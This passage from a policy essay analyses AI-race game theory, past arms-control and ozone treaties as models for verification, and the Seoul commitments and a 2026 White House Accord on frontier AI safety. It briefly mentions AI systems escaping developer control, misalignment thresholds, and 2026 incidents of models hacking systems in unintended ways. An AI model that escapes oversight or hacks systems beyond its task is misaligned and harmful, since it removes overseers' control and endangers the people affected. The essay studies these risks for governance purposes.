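| Outcome | What the states do | Equal states | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
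| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |

In a harmony game, each state sees so much danger that pausing is in its own interest, so the states need little from an agreement. A treaty would mainly help both governments keep that view when a new leader or an impressive product might otherwise change it.

In the trust outcome, the governments face a trust dilemma, so inspection helps most here. An agreement has to give each government good evidence of what the other is doing, but it does not have to penalize racing.

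Under preemption, at least one state would race even if it were certain that the other would pause. The prisoner's dilemma is one such case. A treaty must therefore do more than reassure each side. It could punish racing or make winning less valuable, for example by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits. If such a guarantee lowered W from 1 to 0.7, equal states would reach the trust range at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Two governments with a C of 1.2 would then have a reason to keep a joint pause that they would previously have broken.

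Subversion calls for an unequal bargain, because a treaty that asked the same of both states would offer the laggard too little. At a C of 2, a laggard that is 0.2 behind has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. It accepts the added danger for that improvement, while the frontrunner still prefers to pause. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, though when pre-eminence is very valuable, it works only for some sizes of gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that laggards do not always accept more danger. In its model, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology unused until it has caught up.

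These boundaries depend on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These surveys measure worry about advanced AI in general, not how much danger racing adds or whether a pause would remove it. If racing carried a 5% risk and brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, equal states would need a C of 2.9 to leave preemption. With the risk back at 15% and σ doubled to 0.2, they would need a C of about 0.8, since neither state could be confident that a sprint would win.

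Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This shows that concern has grown, but a government can fund a safety institute and still value victory more than safety. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a W close to 1. A state will pause only if C is large compared with W, and none of the polls measured that comparison.

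### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

People who favour racing often argue that if one country does not build the technology, a worse one will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If the argument is right, inspections alone will not sustain restraint, whereas in a trust dilemma they could.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the same race can take either form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to normal development while its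 rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game, if c is larger. Say that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected prize by 20. If the danger costs 10, both countries accelerate. If it costs 30, each prefers normal development as long as the other does the same.

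In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the harm is done as soon as one country accelerates. Holding back alone therefore makes nobody safer, and a country always accelerates if its rival does. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins. A careful state that comes first prevents a disaster, so caution can be worthwhile even against a racing rival. If a reckless developer can still cause a catastrophe after a careful one has won, the bleaker assumption of Abraham and colleagues is closer to the truth.

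Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a policy and keep to it over many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Until it arrives, both earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. Suppose accelerating alone is worth a net 10 in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, normal development needs to earn only about 1.1 more per round than acceleration to keep both countries from speeding up. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 10 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in a given round. If the countries can instead react to each other, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently once the other cheats, but this requires being able to detect the cheating.

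*The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and draw three conclusions from it. A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent might attack the other side's data centres before the system was ready. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own government. A state that wants above all to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds the system.

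This argument is a strong reply to someone who would race only out of fear. It is weaker against a government that wants dominance or trusts its engineers to keep control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, although that probability determines how much weight the second danger deserves. Their argument also depends heavily on the race not being a prisoner's dilemma. They write that inspections do not change the payoffs, and that no realistic commitment could do so when a state's survival is at stake. If the race were a prisoner's dilemma, their own reasoning implies that sanctions would be unlikely to stop it.

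Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They reject this picture. They concede that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but argue that no rival is certain to and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. In 2025 they did not believe that the United States and China were yet racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence.

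In these models, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the shared danger is large enough compared with the gain from coming first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The models differ on how large the danger and the gain are. None of this work measures how governments value the outcomes, but Trump's remarks suggest that his government believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the true payoffs, a treaty could still fail unless evidence of the danger changed that belief first.

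### What winning is worth

Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage to show where it leads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate the losers. They note that losing would be much less frightening without such dominance, because other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up. Rendall and colleagues report two reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others expect spies to steal the winner's methods before it can exploit them. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a decisive advantage would require very sudden progress, since rivals would match or sabotage a project that improved step by step.

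A smaller prize gives less reason to race, but it may also give less reason for restraint, because an AI that cannot defeat a rival's armed forces is less likely to defeat its maker's. Roussel and colleagues let the prize and the danger vary separately, as do Abraham and colleagues, who list this among the limits of their model. If the two rise and fall together, a smaller prize reduces the incentive to race less than it would alone. For example, if the prize (W) falls from 1 to 0.5 while the danger (C) falls from 2 to 1, the equivalent enmity falls only from 0.33 to 0.25.

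Some of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list do not require an all-powerful system. Rapid change could overload one institution after another until society broke down. Competitive pressure could also lead people to hand over more and more decisions to obedient AI systems until nobody was in charge. A race could bring about either outcome without giving anyone a decisive advantage. If so, racing remains very dangerous but winning is worth less, so restraint becomes easier to agree on.

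They also describe an argument for racing that challenges the models. Progress in alignment may depend on studying more capable systems and using them as researchers. Slowing AI development would then slow alignment research too, and a pause would improve safety less than expected. Roussel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a state that pauses faces no risk of losing control. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, an agreement to pause would still help, but states would have less reason to sign it.

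### Players who know the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team knows exactly how safe its AI is. They mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement but don't model it. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat the cost of losing control as an objective quantity and give racing a fixed risk that both states know. They suggest that later work could let states hold different beliefs about the cost. Every disaster in these two models therefore results from a risk that someone knowingly took, so both models belong to the accepted-risk route.

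The safety floor depends on this knowledge. In the example, Leader chose 0.8 because Laggard could not go below 0.5. Suppose Leader's tests miss some flaws, so that a system it rates at 0.8 is really at 0.5. The risk of disaster is then 50% instead of 20%. Leader still believes it has exceeded the standard, and an inspector who uses the same tests will agree. Greater fear of disaster would not correct the mistake. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state multiplies C by the chance that its system escapes control. If the state wrongly puts that chance at zero, even an enormous C gives it no reason to hold the system back.

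## Three past treaties and what they did to the incentive to cheat

In a formal model, the modeller picks the chance of catching a cheat, but governments negotiating a real treaty have to agree who may enter which building and what happens to a country that breaks the rules. They settled these matters very differently in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Four questions help to compare the three: what a party could gain by cheating, how likely others were to notice, whether they had time to respond, and what inspections would have revealed besides compliance.

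### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

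Without inspectors, the Soviet Union could cheat with little risk of exposure and gain a weapon that the United States had renounced in 1969. But the United States also could not prove that it had stopped. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were running a similar programme until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. Someone who believes a rival is cheating will want to race even in a trust dilemma. The Soviet programme stayed secret for well over a decade, so other countries could not respond in time.

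Negotiators later tried to add inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without reliably catching cheats.

### Counting missiles

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination.

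Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes five types of on-site inspection. The two countries first exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and baseline inspectors checked the lists. Other teams watched the eliminations, confirmed that bases had closed, or arrived at short notice to look for missiles that should no longer have been there. The fifth type was permanent, with each side stationing inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants to check what came out.

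The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the plant had produced the banned SS-20 missile and still produced the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like it from the outside. Satellite images might not have been enough to tell the two apart. One participant told The Moscow Times (2012) that a generation of officers on both sides had also learned to work together.

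Each country kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so either one would have gained little by secretly keeping a few banned missiles, and the other would have had time to respond.

INF inspections ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, although the ban had no end date. An American team stayed at Votkinsk under a different treaty, START, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records that the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. The United States therefore identified the alleged cheating without INF inspectors, but took at least six years to leave. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that such delays fit a pattern, in which Washington is reluctant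 to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and goes on observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a rival could expect to lose little even if inspectors caught it cheating.

### When proof is dangerous

An arms race is expensive, and a state could prove that it was not arming by letting its rival inspect it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), the source of the point about military secrets in *The Manhattan Trap*, explains why states seldom do so. The rival could use what its inspectors learn to attack the inspected state or win an arms race against it. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also be too dangerous to accept.

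In their model, one state may try to arm in secret, and another offers it a reward for not trying. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state complies if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward on offer, G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from the cheating being discovered, either because the other state notices the effort or because the finished weapon reveals it.

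Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. Inspectors then need at least a 28% chance of noticing cheating if λ is 10%, and at least 69% if λ is 20%. Inspection therefore has to be much more thorough when cheating can succeed quickly.

Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each was complying. They could make inspections so thorough that cheating would give neither a head start. A deal fails when inspections that thorough would leave the inspected state too exposed.

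In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to a single production plant. They also had a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the risk acceptable.

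Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Vaynman returns to such changes in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which, according to the New Books Network, argues that political upheaval at home can make arms control possible.

In Iraq, inspections failed although there was little left to find. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he continued to obstruct inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the programmes was also responsible for his safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so access that could prove his compliance could also help someone plan a coup. American officials took his obstruction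 as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. Spies could watch the shipyards, and a battleship took years to build, so rivals had time to respond. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories and mechanics could quickly switch to war work. Inspectors could have checked compliance, but Britain refused to admit them, partly to hide that some of its military stocks were dangerously low.

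### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its drafters worried that a country could refuse to join, avoid the cost of replacing CFCs, and still benefit from the ozone that others protected. If every country reasoned that way, none would join, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

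The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that treaties like this must be self-enforcing, meaning that each country has an interest in joining and complying when the others do. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that an effective treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a large change in behaviour. A treaty can easily do one or two of these, but doing all three is hard. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. But it could demand a generous new target before agreeing to that period, or miss its target again, so the penalty worked only if the offender cooperated.

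Barrett contrasts this with a World Trade Organization dispute. The United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, and the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat worked because the injured party could carry it out and had a reason to.

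The Montreal Protocol bans trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products that contain them. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a simple version of Barrett's model. There are N countries, and z of them have already joined. Joining has a net cost c, and a country loses g for every country with which it can no longer trade. If it stays out, it loses trade with the z members. If it joins, it loses trade with the other N − z − 1 countries. Joining is therefore better when

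g × (2z + 1 − N) > c

Say there are 101 countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 10 and benefits every country by 2, so c is 8. Each lost trading partner costs 0.2. A country's payoffs are then as follows.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −18 | 10 |
| 50 | 92 | 100 |
| 70 | 136 | 136 |
| 100 | 202 | 190 |

In this example, each country prefers to stay out until more than 70 others have joined, and then prefers to join. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a trust dilemma with many players. If losing each trading partner reduced its payoff by less than 0.08, a country would stay out even if everyone else had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise conclude that when trade is tied to a shared benefit, countries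 at best still have to coordinate on the good outcome.

The threat was also credible. If members cut production while trade stayed open, factories could move to non-members and sell the chemicals back, a problem known as leakage. A trade ban prevents this, so members had their own reason to impose one. Barrett reports that they never had to do so. Richer countries also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. India at first resisted because it planned to expand its CFC industry, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, but the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined.

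A country that cheated by secretly making CFCs saved some money but could not dominate other countries. Cheating was also hard to hide for long. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foaming agent, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Ozone recovers over decades, which left time to stop the source. Information about refrigerant factories also had little military use, unlike information about missile plants.

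*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other circumstances that helped: a strong scientific consensus, available substitutes, and benefits so large that acting alone made sense for some influential states. Barrett adds that the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. The treaty's success is therefore a weaker guide to a case in which the benefits are disputed and nobody has a substitute.

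### Chips, weights and uses

AI has something in common with each of the weapons and chemicals in these treaties. The chips that train large models are physical objects, and the largest data centres, like battleships under construction, are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips much as they counted missiles. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are more like a germ culture, because someone can copy them in secret and a stolen copy is as good as the original. Algorithms are even easier to hide, because a researcher can memorise one. A treaty could therefore limit the training of new systems more easily than it could recall a dangerous one that had already spread.

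The gain from cheating on an AI agreement might be far larger than in any of the three treaties. A few hidden SS-20s would hardly have changed the balance of power, while some governments expect the first superintelligence to decide it. Secret progress could also be quick, especially if AI systems did much of the research. Both G and λ in Coe and Vaynman's inequality would then be high, and inspectors would need a very good chance of detecting cheating. Setting the limit well below the dangerous level would lower that requirement somewhat. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting nuclear arms to a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one extra weapon matters less.

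It is also hard to tell what an AI system is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies the dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms look nearly the same and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine algorithms, training data and plans for use, which would reveal military and commercial secrets.

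They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They argue that countries could accept nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. A visit to an AI developer, however, might reveal how a country plans its logistics, flies its drones and defends its networks.

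This objection is strong against a treaty that bans only military AI, but weaker against one that limits all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a system was for. Coe and Vaynman mention an equivalent from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and used spies to check compliance. But they would have had to give up cars and tractors, which is too great a sacrifice. A cap on training compute has the same drawback, since it would delay medical and economic benefits along with the dangers. It would be more attractive if it applied only to the few largest runs and left existing systems in use.

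Inspectors might also learn less than Vaynman and Volpe fear. Researchers are working on ways to check how many chips a country has, and what kind of computation the chips perform, without reading the models. The INF sensor at Votkinsk did a similar job for missiles. Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a neutral inspector who would report only whether a state had complied, but the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one. Even a chip count could reveal where to aim a missile or how much computing power an army could use in a crisis. Gan's calculations of how long a monitored pause could last include the resources spent on monitoring but not this security risk, so the real limit could be shorter.

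A historical analysis in War on the Rocks finds that rivals have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, calls for baseline safety standards backed by verification.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI easy to recognise, for example through separate hardware or digital watermarks. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and the space rockets stood in the open, so an observer could tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from profitable markets. But these labels would do little about misalignment,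 because a civilian system that escaped its developer's control could be as dangerous as a military one, even if it was correctly labelled.

The trade ban is harder to transfer to AI. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it, and the threat would be credible because it would also slow the outsiders down. This might bring in smaller states that depend on foreign chips, but there is no tipping point between two great powers. Barrett's condition reduces to g > c when N = 2, so the loss of trade with one partner would have to outweigh the whole gain from racing. That loss would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant.

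The way the Montreal parties revised their limits may be easier to copy. The OECD lists the treaty's formal use of scientific, economic and technical knowledge among its main innovations, along with its procedure for tightening controls step by step. Panels of experts regularly assess the ozone layer and the available substitutes. If the evidence supports it, the parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the agreement seven times. An AI treaty would need something similar, since better algorithms let a hidden project achieve more with the same chips, and a safe limit in one year could be too loose in the next. But while the ozone panels could measure the gas in the air, scientists have no comparable instrument for misalignment, so members could disagree about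 whether the evidence justified a tighter limit.

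## The Seoul commitments: a shared standard for when not to deploy

AI companies have tried once to agree in advance when a model is too dangerous to release. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, whose only signatory was Zhipu. Four more companies joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

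Each company promised to publish a safety framework, and the original 16 had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to do so. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, require a company to name the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It may continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If it cannot get the risk that low, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

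This undertaking applies directly to the accepted-risk route, and the signatories made no exception for a company with a reckless rival. But they may change their approach if they publicly explain why. OpenAI could therefore add its competitor clause in 2025, and Anthropic could drop its pause pledge in 2026, without leaving the agreement.

### How a common floor changes the payoffs

Suppose two companies each have a model that needs a $10 million safeguard before release. If only one company skips the safeguard, it gets to market sooner and takes $30 million of business from the other. Every unprotected model also costs each company an expected $15 million through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust. The payoffs, in millions of dollars and with Company A's first, are as follows.

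| | Company B installs the safeguard | Company B skips it |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Company A installs the safeguard** | −10, −10 | −55, 15 |
| **Company A skips it** | 15, −55 | −30, −30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company is $25 million better off skipping the safeguard whatever its rival does. A shared rule solves it if the expected cost of breaking the rule exceeds that gain:

t × q × F > 25

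As before, q is the chance of detection and F is the loss to a detected cheater. The new term, t, is the chance that the threshold clearly covers the model. A company that skips the safeguard expects to lose t × q × F. If t is 100%, q is 50% and F is 60, the expected loss is 30, so both companies install the safeguard. If the threshold is vaguer and t falls to 70%, the expected loss falls to 21 and both skip the safeguard again. Even a large fine therefore does little when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

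The Seoul signatories set no common threshold. Each company writes its own, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who welcomed the commitments, warned at the time that thresholds needed to be interoperable. The next day 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that China was not among them. Companies that set their own thresholds also have a conflict of interest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that they may underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

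The signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, but they did not set up a body to inspect companies. A company could meet the second commitment by saying that no outsiders take part.

The commitments also set no penalty, so a company that breaches them risks only its reputation. That risk can still influence companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators.

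The commitments may also fail to cover the developers for whom a common floor matters most. In the two-team race model, the floor worked mainly by constraining the team that was behind. But the Seoul signatories limited their promises to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer a few months behind could argue that its model is not covered.

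### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories when the deadline passed and found that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025 the list still had no framework from Nvidia, which published one later.

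By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A later copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, namely 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight companies that broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. An American company worried about careless Chinese competitors therefore learns almost nothing about them from the Seoul process.

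Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and the grades cover what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the median company could close a little under half of its gap to a full score by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

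### What the frameworks promise

METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks include conditions for halting a planned release. So fewer than half of the 20 signatories had published such conditions, the part of a framework that matters most for the accepted-risk route. Some of the conditions are weak. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it considers the risks "material and unjustifiable". Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a competitor's could pass. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% on its commitment to stop.

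Google DeepMind also weakened its framework in 2025. The new version lets it justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. The standards of four leading developers, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, now depend partly on what others do. If one of them lowers its precautions, the rest can cite that as a reason to lower theirs, which is nearly the opposite of a shared minimum standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore them, but this is a reason to bind every company to the same thresholds.

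The companies differ most on loss of control, the danger most closely connected with misalignment. The table draws on METR and on Stelling and colleagues, and describes the frameworks as of late 2025.

| Company | What it tracks | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI that improves itself | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
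| Google DeepMind | AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment | "Substantially accelerating" research; the misalignment levels are only exploratory |
| xAI | Loss of control | No stated level of acceptable risk |
| Meta | Only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons | No threshold |
| Cohere | Rejects autonomy risks because it finds the research immature | No threshold |

The same model could exceed OpenAI's threshold and not be covered by Meta's framework. Google previously used a figure that outsiders could at least try to check, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but removed it in the 2025 revision. The thresholds for AI research also measure what a model can do rather than whether it is misaligned, and a company needs some evidence of misalignment before it can knowingly withhold a misaligned model.

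Frameworks are even weaker on what to do once a model crosses the threshold. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, the lowest for any group of safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, promised to develop "an affirmative case" that such a model was safe, without describing how it would make one. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody yet knows which measures would work. But under the Seoul terms, a company with no method for keeping a risk below the threshold would have to stop.

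### A release without the promised document

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the one for cyberattacks, Stelling and colleagues report. The following month xAI published its final framework without those thresholds. The draft may not have bound the company, but a threshold that a developer can delete after crossing it offers little protection.

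The six companies on METR's later list had no framework, so any advanced models they released between the Paris deadline and the end of 2025 came without the one they had promised.

Google handled Gemini 2.5 Pro better. It disclosed that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Although Google still released the model, the disclosure let competitors and governments see that it was approaching a limit it had set itself. This helps companies judge whether their rivals are taking the same precautions.

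Outsiders still have to trust the company's account. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether developers follow their own rules, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to this. But Anthropic asked its reviewers to check only its procedures, not whether the results were safe. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

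Frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four revisions of Anthropic's policy after version 3.0 of February 2026. Frequent revisions can be a sign that a company is learning, and Anthropic gave detailed reasons for the largest change. But frequent revisions also make it harder for a competitor to rely on a promise for the length of a development project.

### The White House Accord

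On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

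All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the Accord added no new developers, and it included no foreign ones. Its main addition is the outside auditor, which was optional under the Seoul commitments. It also addresses the 2026 break-ins by requiring companies to ensure that their models do not hack systems "in unintended ways".

However, none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended, so a developer with lax rules could pass by following them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, although they will meet regularly to develop standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance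 services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when each developer can choose its own auditor.

The Accord may raise the chance of discovering a breach, which is q in the inequality. That chance would rise further if Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate promises to let evaluators work inside their companies. The Accord does little for t because it sets no thresholds, and little for F because it has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also does not reassure American developers about competition from China, since no Chinese company or government is a party to it.

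### Whether voluntary standards become binding

Supporters of the Seoul commitments did not expect them to be enough on their own. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the British government's announcement but said other regulation would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for national laws.

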